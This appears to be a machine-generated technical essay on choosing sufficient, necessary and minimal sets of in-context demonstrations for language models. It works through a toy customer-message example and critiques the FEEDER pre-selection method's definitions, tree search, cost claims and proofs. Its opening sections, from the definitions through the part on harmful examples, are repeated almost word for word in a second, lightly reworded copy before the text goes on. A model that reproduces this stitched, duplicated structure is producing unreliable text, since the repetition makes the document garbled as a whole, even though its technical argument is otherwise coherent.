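# Choosing a minimal set of in-context examples that is sufficient and necessary

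## What sufficient, necessary and minimal mean for prompt examples

In-context learning is a way of getting a language model, a program trained to continue text, to do a task by putting worked examples in its prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that training has set, do not change, so the examples have an effect only while they are in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the practice its name when they presented OpenAI's GPT-3. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints the short prompt with which they illustrated it:

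```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

The first line is an instruction. The second is a demonstration, an input with its correct output. The third is the query, the new input that the model must answer. A prompt with k demonstrations is k-shot, so this prompt is one-shot, and without the sea otter demonstration it would be zero-shot. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens (word fragments) that GPT-3 could process at once. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit.

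Demonstrations usually come from a pool, a labelled training set much larger than one prompt needs, and accuracy depends on which ones are chosen. In *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, Chang and Jia (2022) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They used 50 prompts, each with four demonstrations drawn at random. Accuracy averaged 77.8% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, and the worst prompt scored 50.8%, about the same as random guessing.

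Newer models seem less sensitive to which demonstrations they are given. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, with ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Changing the set moved accuracy by a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The tasks and the number of shots differ from Chang and Jia's, so comparing the two figures does not show how much models have improved. Shuffling a fixed set moved accuracy by 2.0 points, nearly as much as replacing it. This result is in tension with the usual emphasis on selection, which *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, calls the most critical factor.

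Pre-selection shrinks a pool of demonstrations once, before any query arrives. Retrieval chooses demonstrations from the pool for each query, often by their similarity to it. Data pruning removes examples from a training set before the model is trained on it. A coreset is a small subset meant to stand in for the whole set. The term "pre-selection" comes from *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), whose method, FEEDER, searches for a subset of the pool that is both sufficient and necessary. Both terms need precise definitions before anyone can test for them.

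### Sufficiency

A set of demonstrations is sufficient for a given model and target set of inputs if the model answers every input in the target set correctly with those demonstrations in its prompt. The target set may be the whole pool, a separate test set or a single query. Since the order of demonstrations matters, the definition also assumes a fixed rule for arranging them.

Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customer messages under its own codes: F7 for a billing problem, R2 for a faulty product, and "spam" for junk. The pool holds four demonstrations: a and a2 are billing complaints marked F7, b is a fault report marked R2, and c is an advertisement marked "spam". The target set contains messages of all three kinds. The model can identify junk without a demonstration, but it cannot guess the codes F7 and R2 and needs one demonstration of each.

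| Demonstrations in the prompt | Billing problems | Faults | Junk | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| {b} | wrong | right | right | no |
| {a, a2, c} | right | wrong | right | no |
| {a, b} | right | right | right | yes |
| {a2, b} | right | right | right | yes |
| {a, a2, b, c} | right | right | right | yes |

The pool has 16 subsets, counting the empty one. Only the six that contain b and at least one of a and a2 are sufficient.

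Examples that are sufficient for one model might not be for another, so they have to be checked on each new model. In a test on a single question, about what took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write five statements of the relevant fact. Any one of the five was enough for GPT-3.5-turbo to answer correctly, but GPT-J needed the first or the fifth. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, ran a fuller test on six models, though they cut pieces of text inside the demonstrations instead of dropping whole ones. They kept each cut only if the model still produced the same logical formulas for two test inputs. At the least random setting, they could cut 87.3% of the 1,749 characters for Llama-3.3-70B but only 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B. The text left over for Qwen-2.5-32B produced no valid output in any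 of the other five models, while the text left over for Gemma-2-9B worked in all five, with a mean accuracy of 96.7%.

Requiring a correct answer on every input is also very demanding. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested eight models on the hard logic problems in ProverQA, and none reached 88% with either zero or eight demonstrations. By the strict definition, no prompt they tried was sufficient for that test set. The usual remedy is to require only that the score reach a threshold. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study the same kind of problem for classifiers, where the goal is to find a small set S of input features that explains a decision and has a score v(S) of at least δ. Setting δ to 1 restores the strict definition. Jin and colleagues set the threshold at the full pool's performance.

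### Necessity

An example is necessary relative to a context (a particular set of demonstrations that includes it) if removing it turns at least one correct answer wrong. Leave-one-out measures this by removing one example at a time and running the model again.

When the whole pool is the context, every answer stays right if either a or a2 is removed, because F7 still appears in the other. Removing c changes no answers either. Without b, R2 no longer appears and the fault reports come out wrong, so b is the only example that is necessary relative to the whole pool. But {b} is not sufficient, because it doesn't contain F7. Keeping only the examples found necessary by leave-one-out on the pool would therefore produce a prompt that fails on every billing problem.

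This happens because a and a2 are redundant, so either can be removed as long as the other stays. In the smaller context {a, b}, a is necessary. If every example in the pool had a second copy, no example would be necessary under leave-one-out, even though the pool would be as useful as before. An example is therefore necessary only relative to a context, which in FEEDER's formal definition is the whole training set.

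Qiu and colleagues use a graded version of the same idea. They define an example's utility as the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it, given a specified set of other demonstrations and a specified distribution of queries. Utility is positive when the example helps and negative when it hurts. The yes-or-no definition has no separate name for examples that hurt.

### Inclusion-minimal sets and the smallest set

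A sufficient set is inclusion-minimal if removing any example or group of examples makes at least one answer wrong. Both {a, b} and {a2, b} are inclusion-minimal, and every example in each set is necessary relative to that set. This pool therefore has no single minimal set, and if a method returns {a, b}, that does not establish that a2 is a worse example than a.

Both sets here are also as small as any sufficient set can be, but an inclusion-minimal set can be larger. Suppose we add a fifth demonstration, d, in which a customer complains of being charged twice for a broken kettle and the shop has marked the message "F7, R2". If the model infers both codes from it, {d} is the smallest sufficient set. {a, b} is twice the size but still inclusion-minimal, because removing either member would make it insufficient. Bassan and colleagues call inclusion-minimal sets "subset-minimal" and the smallest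 sufficient sets "cardinally minimal".

A smallest sufficient set is always inclusion-minimal, but an inclusion-minimal set need not be the smallest. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) gives a short proof of the first claim, for reasoning steps instead of demonstrations. If one element could be removed, the remaining set would be sufficient and smaller, which contradicts the assumption that the original set was the smallest. There may also be a great many inclusion-minimal sets. If any ten examples from a pool of 20 are sufficient and no nine are, then all 184,756 sets of ten are inclusion-minimal. Bassan and colleagues prove that in their setting the number can grow roughly as 2^n/√n, where n is the number of features.

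Sometimes the minimal set is empty. If the shop's instruction explains what F7 and R2 mean, the model may sort the whole batch correctly with no demonstrations. The empty set is then sufficient, and because it is a subset of every other set, it is the only inclusion-minimal sufficient set. This matters in practice with strong models, because a subset that "preserves accuracy" may do no better than no examples at all. Any claim that a subset is sufficient therefore needs to be reported with the zero-shot score.

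### When adding an example does harm

So far, including c has made no difference. Now suppose that it causes one wrong answer. The batch contains a terse fault report, "Dead on arrival. Call me", which the model marks as spam when c, the advertisement, is in the prompt. {a, b} is still sufficient, but {a, b, c} and the whole pool are not. Only three of the 16 subsets of the original pool now suffice, and none of them contains c.

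Adding good examples to a prompt can lower a real model's accuracy. In *Finding Support Examples for In-Context Learning*, Li and Qiu (2023) report two film-review examples that gave GPT2-L, a small model from 2019, accuracies of 82.0% and 85.3% when used separately but only 56.0% when used together. Among recent models the effect is smaller and less regular. On the hard ProverQA problems, Qiu and colleagues measured 87.3% for Gemma-4-31B with no demonstrations and 85.9% with eight correct ones, while Qwen3.5-9B fell from 73.3% to 71.5%. The other six models gained, Llama-3.1-70B by nearly 17 points. These are averages over five runs, and I would not rely much on a gap of one or two points.

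## What sufficient, necessary and minimal mean for prompt examples

In-context learning is a way of getting a language model, a program trained to continue text, to do a task by putting worked examples in its prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that training has set, do not change, so the examples have an effect only while they are in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the practice its name when they presented OpenAI's GPT-3. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints the short prompt with which they illustrated it:

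```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

The first line is an instruction. The second is a demonstration, which is an input with its correct output. The third is the query, the new input that the model must answer. A prompt with k demonstrations is called k-shot, so this one is one-shot, and it would be zero-shot without the sea otter line. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens (word fragments) that GPT-3 could read at once. On the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting.

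Demonstrations usually come from a pool, a labelled training set much larger than one prompt needs, and accuracy depends on which ones the prompt includes. In *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, Chang and Jia (2022) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative. They used 50 different prompts, each with four randomly drawn demonstrations. Accuracy averaged 77.8% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, and the worst prompt scored 50.8%, close to chance.

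Newer models seem less sensitive to the choice of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5-nano) with ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Accuracy varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Chang and Jia used different tasks and numbers of shots, so comparing the two figures does not show how much newer models have improved. Shuffling a fixed set changed accuracy by 2.0 points, nearly as much as replacing it. This fits poorly with the usual emphasis on selection, which *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, calls the most critical factor.

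Pre-selection shrinks a pool of prompt examples once, before any query arrives. Retrieval chooses examples from the pool for each query, often by their similarity to it. Data pruning removes examples from a training set before training changes the model's weights, and a coreset is a small subset meant to stand in for the whole set. The term "pre-selection" comes from *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Its method, FEEDER, looks for a subset of the pool that is both sufficient and necessary. Both terms need precise definitions before anyone can test whether a subset meets them.

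### Sufficiency

A set of demonstrations is sufficient for a given model and a target set of inputs if the model answers every input in the target set correctly with those demonstrations in its prompt. The target set may be the whole pool, a separate test set or a single query. The definition also assumes a fixed rule for ordering the demonstrations, because their order can affect the model's answers.

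Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customer messages using the shop's own codes: F7 for a billing problem, R2 for a faulty product, and "spam" for junk. In the pool of four demonstrations, a and a2 are billing complaints marked F7, b is a fault report marked R2, and c is an advertisement marked "spam". The target set is a batch of messages of all three kinds. The model can label junk correctly without a demonstration, but it can't infer the codes F7 and R2, so it needs one demonstration of each.

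| Demonstrations in the prompt | Billing problems | Faults | Junk | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| {b} | wrong | right | right | no |
| {a, a2, c} | right | wrong | right | no |
| {a, b} | right | right | right | yes |
| {a2, b} | right | right | right | yes |
| {a, a2, b, c} | right | right | right | yes |

Of the pool's 16 subsets, counting the empty one, only the six that contain b and at least one of a and a2 are sufficient.

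A prompt that is sufficient for one model might not be sufficient for another, so it has to be checked on each. Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write five statements of the fact behind a single question, which asked what took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Any one of the five was enough for GPT-3.5-turbo to answer correctly, but only the first or the fifth was enough for GPT-J. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, ran a fuller test on six models, though they cut text within demonstrations rather than whole demonstrations. They kept each cut only if the model still produced the same logical formulas for two test inputs. At the least random setting, Llama-3.3-70B could lose 87.3% of the 1,749 characters and Mistral-Small-24B only 38.4%. The text left for Qwen-2.5-32B produced no valid output in any of the other five models, while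 the text left for Gemma-2-9B worked in all five, with a mean accuracy of 96.7%.

Getting every input right is also a very strict requirement. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that none of eight models reached 88% on the hard part of ProverQA, a set of logic problems, with either zero or eight demonstrations. By the strict definition, none of those prompts was sufficient for that test set. The usual remedy is to require only that the score reach a threshold. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study the same kind of problem for the input features that explain a classifier's decision, which they define as finding a small set S whose score v(S) is at least δ. Setting δ to 1 gives the strict definition. Jin and colleagues set the threshold at the full pool's score.

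### Necessity

An example is necessary relative to a context (a particular set of demonstrations that includes it) if removing it turns at least one correct answer wrong. Leave-one-out measures this by removing one example at a time and running the model again.

When the context is the whole pool, removing a leaves every answer right because F7 still appears in a2. Removing only a2 or only c also leaves every answer right. Removing b takes R2 out of the context, and the model gets the fault reports wrong, so b is the only example that is necessary relative to the whole pool. But {b} is not sufficient, because it doesn't contain F7. Running leave-one-out on the pool and keeping only the examples whose removal causes errors would therefore produce a prompt that fails on every billing problem.

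This happens because a and a2 are redundant, so either can be removed as long as the other stays. In the smaller context {a, b}, a is necessary. If every example in the pool were duplicated, none would be necessary under leave-one-out, even though the pool would be as useful as before. A claim that an example is necessary must therefore specify the context, which in FEEDER's formal definition is the whole training set.

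Qiu and colleagues use a graded version of the same idea. They define an example's utility as the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it, for a stated set of other demonstrations and a stated distribution of queries. The example helps if this value is positive and hurts if it is negative. The yes-or-no definition has no separate name for an example that hurts.

### Inclusion-minimal sets and the smallest set

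A sufficient set is inclusion-minimal if removing any example or group of examples makes some answer wrong. Both {a, b} and {a2, b} are inclusion-minimal, so this pool has no unique minimal set, and a method returning {a, b} does not show that a2 is a worse example than a.

Both sets here are also as small as any sufficient set can be, but an inclusion-minimal set can be larger than that. Suppose a fifth demonstration, d, is added, in which a customer complains of a double charge for a broken kettle and the shop has marked the message "F7, R2". If the model learns both codes from d, then {d} is sufficient on its own and is the smallest sufficient set. The set {a, b} is twice the size but still inclusion-minimal, because removing either demonstration would make it insufficient. Bassan and colleagues call an inclusion-minimal sufficient set "subset-minimal" and a sufficient set of the smallest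 possible size "cardinally minimal".

A smallest sufficient set is always inclusion-minimal, but an inclusion-minimal set is not always the smallest. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) proves the first claim for reasoning steps instead of demonstrations. If one element could be removed, the remaining set would be sufficient and smaller, so the original would not have been the smallest. There can also be many inclusion-minimal sets. If any ten examples from a pool of 20 are sufficient and nine never are, all 184,756 sets of ten are inclusion-minimal. Bassan and colleagues prove that in their setting the number of such sets can grow roughly as 2^n/√n, where n is the number of features.

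Sometimes the minimal set is empty. If the shop's instruction spells out what F7 and R2 mean, the model may sort the whole batch correctly with no demonstrations. The empty set is then sufficient, and because it is a subset of every other set, it is the only inclusion-minimal sufficient set. When a subset preserves a strong model's accuracy, the model might have been just as accurate with no examples, so any claim that a subset is sufficient needs to include the zero-shot score.

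### When adding an example does harm

So far c, the advertisement, has made no difference. Now suppose that it causes one wrong answer. The batch contains a terse fault report, "Dead on arrival. Call me", which the model marks as spam when c is in the prompt. The set {a, b} is still sufficient, but {a, b, c} and the whole pool are not. Only three of the original 16 subsets now suffice, and none of them contains c.

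Real models behave this way too. In *Finding Support Examples for In-Context Learning*, Li and Qiu (2023) tested two film-review examples on GPT2-L, a small model from 2019. Accuracy was 82.0% with only the first example in the prompt and 85.3% with only the second, but it fell to 56.0% with both. Among recent models the effect is smaller and less regular. On the hard ProverQA problems, Qiu and colleagues found that adding eight correct demonstrations to a prompt with none lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 85.9% for Gemma-4-31B and from 73.3% to 71.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. The other six models improved, including Llama-3.1-70B, which gained nearly 17 points. The eight-shot scores are averages over five runs, and a drop of one or two points is weak evidence of harm.

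They got a clearer result when they deliberately tried to make the examples harmful. They edited film reviews to flip the sentiment, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.2% with 32 ordinary demonstrations but 66.0% with 32 edited ones, even though every label was still correct. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models' scores hardly changed. A correctly labelled example can therefore still be harmful, at least for smaller models.

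### Why exhaustive search fails

The sure way to find a smallest sufficient set is to try every subset, starting with the smallest. A pool of N examples has 2^N subsets, so twenty examples give just over a million. For a pool of 1,000, the size that Chang and Jia used, the number of subsets has 302 digits. Testing each subset means running the model on every input in the target set.

The number of possible prompts grows further if order matters. Even the four-example pool then yields 65 different prompts. The number can remain large even when the size of the set is fixed in advance. Li and Qiu consider choosing 8 demonstrations from a shortlist of 50, which allows about 537 million combinations. Each combination has 40,320 possible orders, for a total of more than 21 trillion prompts.

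Deletion takes far fewer tests, one for each of the N examples in the pool. It starts with the whole pool, goes through the examples once, and removes each one if all the answers stay right without it. With the original four examples and a harmless c, a pass that begins with a ends at {a2, b}, and a pass that begins with a2 ends at {a, b}. If the pool also contains d and the pass removes d first, it ends with two examples, even though d alone would have been enough.

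Deletion also assumes that adding an example never does harm. Bassan and colleagues show for input features that removing elements one at a time is sure to reach an inclusion-minimal set when this assumption holds, but can fail when it does not. With the harmful c in the pool, the whole pool is not sufficient, so deletion has no sufficient set to start from. Deletion can also stop too early. Suppose another example, e, cancels the harm that c does but causes similar harm when c is absent. Then {a, b, c, e} is sufficient and removing any one example makes it insufficient, so deletion stops with all four, even though removing c and e together would leave {a, b}, which is also sufficient.

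## FEEDER's definition and search algorithm

FEEDER shrinks a pool once and passes what remains to an ordinary selector, which then picks the demonstrations for each query. Jin and colleagues state the aim as an optimisation problem. Let T be the pool and F a subset of it. Let L(F, T) be the model's loss (its error, summed over inputs) on the inputs in T when the demonstrations in F are in the prompt. The problem is then:

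```
minimise     |F|   over all subsets F of T
subject to   L(F, T) ≤ L(T, T)
```

FEEDER uses the pool's inputs in place of the test queries, which are unseen at this stage. A solution always exists because T itself meets the constraint.

Checking the constraint is harder, because L(T, T) is the loss with the entire pool in the prompt, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the pool is too large for that. Such a prompt would also contain the correct answer to every target input, so even a weak model might score well by copying. FEEDER's search therefore runs many small tests, each using a few examples as the prompt for a few others, and computes neither side of the inequality.

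### Plugging in and unplugging

The definitions use two operations. Plugging in adds a demonstration to the prompt, and unplugging removes one. C is the set of demonstrations in the prompt before the operation, and S is whether the model answers the input correctly with that prompt.

One example is sufficient for another if adding it to the prompt makes the model answer the other's input correctly. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which country Sherlock Holmes lives in. If a demonstration gives London as the answer to which city he lives in, the model can infer that the country is the United Kingdom.

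One example is necessary for a second if the model answers the second's input correctly with the first in the prompt, but wrongly once the first is removed. Suppose the model knows nothing about Holmes beyond one demonstration, which gives his address as 221B Baker Street, London. The model can name his city with that demonstration in the prompt, but might answer New York once it is removed.

Both definitions extend to sets. Sufficiency keeps its usual meaning, with the other set's inputs as the target set. A set is necessary for a target set if unplugging any part of it makes at least one correct answer wrong. In the example, one demonstration places Holmes in Baker Street, another places Baker Street in London, and the question is again which country he lives in. A model that does not know where Baker Street is needs both facts, so the pair is sufficient and necessary, although neither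 demonstration is sufficient alone.

A FEEDER set is a subset F of the pool that meets two conditions:

1. With an empty prompt the model gets at least one of the pool's inputs wrong, and with F in the prompt it gets them all right.
2. With the whole pool in the prompt the model gets them all right, and unplugging any non-empty part of F from the pool makes at least one answer wrong.

The main text and the appendix define sufficiency between two examples differently. In the main text, S has to be "wrong", so the demonstration must correct a mistake. In the appendix, S can take any value, so a demonstration also counts as sufficient for an input the model could already answer correctly without it, as long as the answer stays correct when the demonstration is added. The search uses the appendix's looser definition, which affects which examples it discards.

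### Pearl's probabilities of causation

The terms come from work on causes and effects. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, restate three quantities that Judea Pearl defined in 1999 for a possible cause x and an outcome y. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that y would not have happened without x, given that both did happen. Epidemiologists use it to ask whether an exposure accounts for a patient's disease. The probability of sufficiency, PS, starts from a case where neither happened, such as a healthy person who was never exposed, and is the chance that x would have produced y. PNS, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is the chance that y happens with x and does not happen without it. Writing x′ and y′ for the absence of x and y, the three obey the equation

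```
PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS
```

In FEEDER, x is the presence of a demonstration and y is a correct answer. Jin and colleagues give an equation of the same form, but their versions of PN and PS leave out the "given" clauses. Their PS is the chance of a correct answer with the demonstration, and their PN is the chance of a wrong answer without it.

The equation then fails in general. For example, suppose a demonstration corrects the model's answers to two of four questions, and the model gets the third right and the fourth wrong with or without it, so PNS is 1/2. If the demonstration is in the prompt half the time for each question, P(x, y) and P(x′, y′) are both 3/8. Under Pearl's definitions, PN and PS are both 2/3, and the equation correctly gives 1/2. Without the "given" clauses, both are 3/4, and the equation gives 9/16. The search never uses this equation, so the error does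 not affect which examples FEEDER keeps.

PNS is easier to measure for a model than for patients. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an exposure, so even a perfect trial usually gives only a range for PNS. With the four questions above, Tian and Pearl's bounds would put it between 1/2 and 3/4. The range shrinks to a single value, here 1/2, if x never prevents y, an assumption they call monotonicity. With a frozen model, an experimenter can observe both outcomes by running the question twice, once with the demonstration and once without, as Jin and colleagues point out. FEEDER's guarantees still depend on monotonicity, which for prompts means that adding a demonstration never turns a right answer wrong.

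### The tree search

The search starts by treating every example as a group of one. In each round it pairs up the groups. For each pair, it puts the first group in an otherwise empty prompt and checks whether the model answers every input in the second group correctly. It then swaps the two groups and checks again. What happens next depends on the results:

- If both checks succeed, the search keeps the smaller group, or the second one if they are the same size.
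- If only one succeeds, it keeps the group that was in the prompt for that check.
- If neither succeeds, it merges the two groups and keeps everything.

A group without a partner passes through the round unchanged. The surviving groups enter the next round, and a full search continues until one group is left.

We can run the algorithm by hand on eight messages to the shop that codes billing problems as F7 and faults as R2. As before, the model recognises junk unaided and needs one demonstration of each code, and no message does any harm. The first round goes as follows.

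| Pair | First message as prompt for second | Second message as prompt for first | Search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (billing), 2 (billing) | right | right | 2 |
| 3 (fault), 4 (junk) | right | wrong | 3 |
| 5 (billing), 6 (fault) | wrong | wrong | 5 and 6 |
| 7 (junk), 8 (junk) | right | right | 8 |

The second round starts with the groups {2}, {3}, {5, 6} and {8}. Billing and fault messages do not help with each other, so the search merges {2} and {3}. The group {5, 6} is sufficient for junk message 8, but 8 does not help with 5 or 6, so the search keeps {5, 6} and drops 8. In the third round, {2, 3} and {5, 6} are each sufficient for the other. They are the same size, so the search keeps the second, {5, 6}. The pool has shrunk from eight messages to five, then four, then two, and no smaller set would be sufficient.

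Even a full search can return unnecessary examples, because it never splits a group once it has merged it. Suppose the shop adds a code D4 for late deliveries, and the pool holds a billing message, a fault, a second billing message and a late delivery, in that order. The first round merges the first two messages into one group and the last two into another. In the second round, neither group is sufficient for the other, since the first lacks D4 and the second lacks R2. The search therefore merges them and returns all four messages, even though only one of the billing messages is needed.

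Two settings control how far the search goes. K is the number of rounds in the tree. If the search stops after K rounds, it returns the union of the remaining groups, which for the eight messages is {2, 3, 5, 6, 8} at K = 1. R is the number of runs. Each new run splits the groups left by the last run into single examples and starts again from the bottom of the tree. A second run with K = 1 on the five remaining messages, paired in the same order, would compare 2 with 3 and 5 with 6 and remove nothing. Pairing 2 with 5 and 3 with 6 would remove two messages. The published algorithm doesn't specify an order for the pairs, so the result depends partly on chance. Even the first round on the original eight can leave four to six messages, depending on how they are paired.

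Jin and colleagues describe extra rounds as more careful but more computationally demanding, because later rounds test groups with several demonstrations in the prompt. Extra runs take less computation but are more likely to discard useful demonstrations. In their main experiments, they set both K and R to one, having found that a single round and a single run already worked well.

### What a single round leaves

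With K and R both set to one, the search keeps at least one member of every pair, and therefore at least half of any pool. From a pool of 1,000 copies of the same useful message, it would return 500. If the model needed no demonstrations, the smallest sufficient set would be empty, but the search would still return at least half of the pool.

The default result is therefore not minimal in any of the usual senses, except by chance in a very small pool. Jin and colleagues tell general readers on the paper's conference page that FEEDER "selects the smallest set of essential examples", and the abstract reports good results with "only half the input training data". Half is the lowest figure the default settings allow, not an estimate of how much of the data is essential. A search that could go lower might have found that a tenth was enough.

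A smaller pool does not by itself show that the discarded examples were redundant. The search would also shrink the pool for a model that learned nothing from the demonstrations. If the model guesses at random between two labels, each check succeeds half the time, so both checks fail for only one pair in four, and the search keeps 62.5% of the pool on average. If the model repeats the label in its prompt, the search keeps about 75% of a pool with equal numbers of both labels.

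This matters in practice because the default test is a one-shot prompt, and the models in the paper often do badly with one shot. On SUBJ, a set of sentences to label as subjective or objective, Llama-2 7B scored 42.9% with one randomly chosen demonstration and 48.5% with one chosen for its similarity to the query. These are test-set scores, not results from the search's own checks, but they suggest that chance or a bias towards one label decides many of the checks on this task.

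The looser definition of sufficiency also affects the hand run. The model labels junk correctly without help, so message 3, a fault report, counts as "sufficient" for message 4, an advertisement, and the search drops 4. Under the main text's stricter definition, 3 would not be sufficient for 4 because there was no mistake to correct, and both would stay. Dropping examples that the model can already answer seems sensible if the aim is a small pool, but the single round does it unevenly. Message 8 is no more useful than message 4 and is kept only because its partner was also junk.

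A more general weakness is that each check covers only the discarded example's own input. If message 1 can replace message 2 as a demonstration for message 2's input, the search may drop message 2 without testing whether it would be the better demonstration for other inputs. An easy example can still illustrate a label clearly, and it might have helped with many test queries.

### What the search costs

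Each pair in a single round takes two model calls, each with one demonstration and one query. A pool of N examples makes N/2 pairs, so the search takes N calls, or N − 1 if N is odd. Jin and colleagues give the complexity of the default version as O(log₂ N). For a pool of 1,000, log₂ N is about ten, and ten such calls cannot test 1,000 examples. The logarithm describes the number of rounds in a full tree, since each round halves the number of groups, but every round involves many calls. Jin and colleagues also report that running time is nearly linear in the number of examples, which is consistent with N calls.

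In a deeper tree, the model answers each surviving input once per round, so K rounds take at most KN calls. The hand run took 8 calls in the first round, 5 in the second and 4 in the third. A full tree on 1,000 examples would take at most about 10,000 calls. The prompts also get longer as groups merge, so later calls take more compute.

The search takes little computation compared with an exhaustive search, and it runs once for the whole pool instead of once per query. It must be repeated for each new model. For very large models, Jin and colleagues suggest searching with a smaller model and reusing the subset. That reduces computation but weakens their own case for tailoring the subset to the model that will use it.

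FEEDER also has a shortcut for pools that change often. It keeps the unchanged part of the existing subset in the prompt, treats the model plus that prompt as a new model, and searches only the new or altered examples. Every check then includes the existing demonstrations, and the default subset contains at least half of the original pool, so this looks feasible only for small pools or models that accept very long prompts.

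### Whether the survivors are sufficient

Jin and colleagues give a proof that the surviving subset is sufficient for the whole pool. It relies on two assumptions, one of which is that a merged group is sufficient for each of its parts. They treat this as inherent in merging. It is plausible for a short prompt, where the model can find the answer and copy it, but they do not test it for long prompts.

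The other assumption is that sufficiency is transitive, meaning that if A is sufficient for B and B is sufficient for C, then A is sufficient for C. The support is one case with GPT-3.5-turbo, about where someone called Jerry lives. The model could name his country when given his city, London, and his continent when given the country. It could also name the continent when given only the city.

That chain works because anyone in London is necessarily in the United Kingdom and in Europe, and the model has already learned this. In most of the paper's tasks, the model assigns labels, and one example helps with another because the two are similar. Similarity doesn't carry along a chain as reliably. For example, a complaint about a double charge might help the model label one about a late refund, and the late refund might help it label one about a returned parcel, even if the double charge doesn't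 help with the parcel.

Together, the two assumptions imply monotonicity, meaning that adding demonstrations never turns a right answer wrong. Suppose A is sufficient for C, and B is a larger set that contains A. B is sufficient for A by the first assumption, so B is sufficient for C by transitivity. The default search relies on monotonicity even though it builds no tree beyond the first layer. In the hand run, it checked that message 2, alone in the prompt, was enough for message 1. The proposition, however, concerns a prompt with all five survivors, which the search never ran.

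The paper's results are hard to reconcile with monotonicity. With demonstrations chosen from the full pool by similarity, Llama-2 scored 90.7% on SUBJ with two shots, 86.8% with five and 81.3% with ten. A similarity selector takes the nearest examples first, so going from two shots to ten should normally add eight demonstrations to each query without removing any. Accuracy still fell by 9.4 points, so at least 9.4% of the answers must have changed from right to wrong. Changes in the order of the demonstrations may explain some of this, but the reported variance is only 0.1 or 0.2.

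Two other models also did worse on the same task when given ten shots rather than five. Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters fell from 91.5% to 86.2%, and GPT-neo with 1.3 billion fell from 90.5% to 85.9%. Jin and colleagues suggest that noisy and redundant demonstrations may cause such drops, and they present FEEDER as a remedy. But when Llama-2's demonstrations came from the FEEDER subset, its score still fell, from 92.5% at two shots to 85.8% at ten. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and extra demonstrations may hurt newer ones less. Still, the proposition is unproven without the assumption, and the evidence from the models in the paper is against the assumption.

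Even if the proposition were true, it would have little bearing on FEEDER in use. It describes a prompt that contains every survivor, but the prompts in the experiments contain between one and ten. If the selector does not retrieve message 2, the fact that message 2 was sufficient for message 1 does not affect the answer.

### Pools with no FEEDER set

The second condition in the formal definition tests necessity against the whole pool, so it excludes both of two interchangeable examples. In the four-message pool where a and a2 both show F7, only b is necessary relative to the whole pool. Only b could therefore belong to a FEEDER set, but {b} is not sufficient. The pool has no FEEDER set, even though {a, b} and {a2, b} are both minimal sets.

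The problem is general. Assume for now that adding demonstrations never does harm, and suppose a pool has a FEEDER set F. Unplugging any example outside F leaves all of F in the prompt, so every answer stays right. The examples in F are therefore exactly those that are necessary under leave-one-out on the full pool. Every sufficient set must contain all of them, because removing any one breaks an answer even when the rest of the pool is present. F is therefore the only inclusion-minimal sufficient set, so a FEEDER set can exist only if the pool has exactly one such set.

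Real pools are unlikely to meet that requirement. A large collection of film reviews, for example, will contain many that could replace one another as demonstrations. Jin and colleagues duplicate the entire training set in one of their robustness tests. If one copy of an example is as useful as two, no subset of the doubled pool can satisfy their definition.

The first condition requires the model to get something wrong with an empty prompt, so a pool that a strong model can already handle also has no FEEDER set. The optimisation problem at the start, however, always has a solution, and for the four-message pool the solutions would be {a, b} and {a2, b}. Testing necessity against F instead of the whole pool would bring the definition into line with that problem, or at least with the weaker aim of inclusion-minimality. The Baker Street example already tests necessity this way, since its prompt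 contains only the two demonstrations in question.

### The exact algorithms

Jin and colleagues also give two deletion algorithms that they describe as exact. The more thorough one begins with the whole pool in the prompt and lists every example that it can remove alone without making a correct answer wrong. It treats each listed example as a group and compares all pairs of groups, merging two groups if it can remove both together. At the end of each round, it keeps the merged groups and the largest group so far. When one group is left, it deletes that group from the pool and returns the rest.

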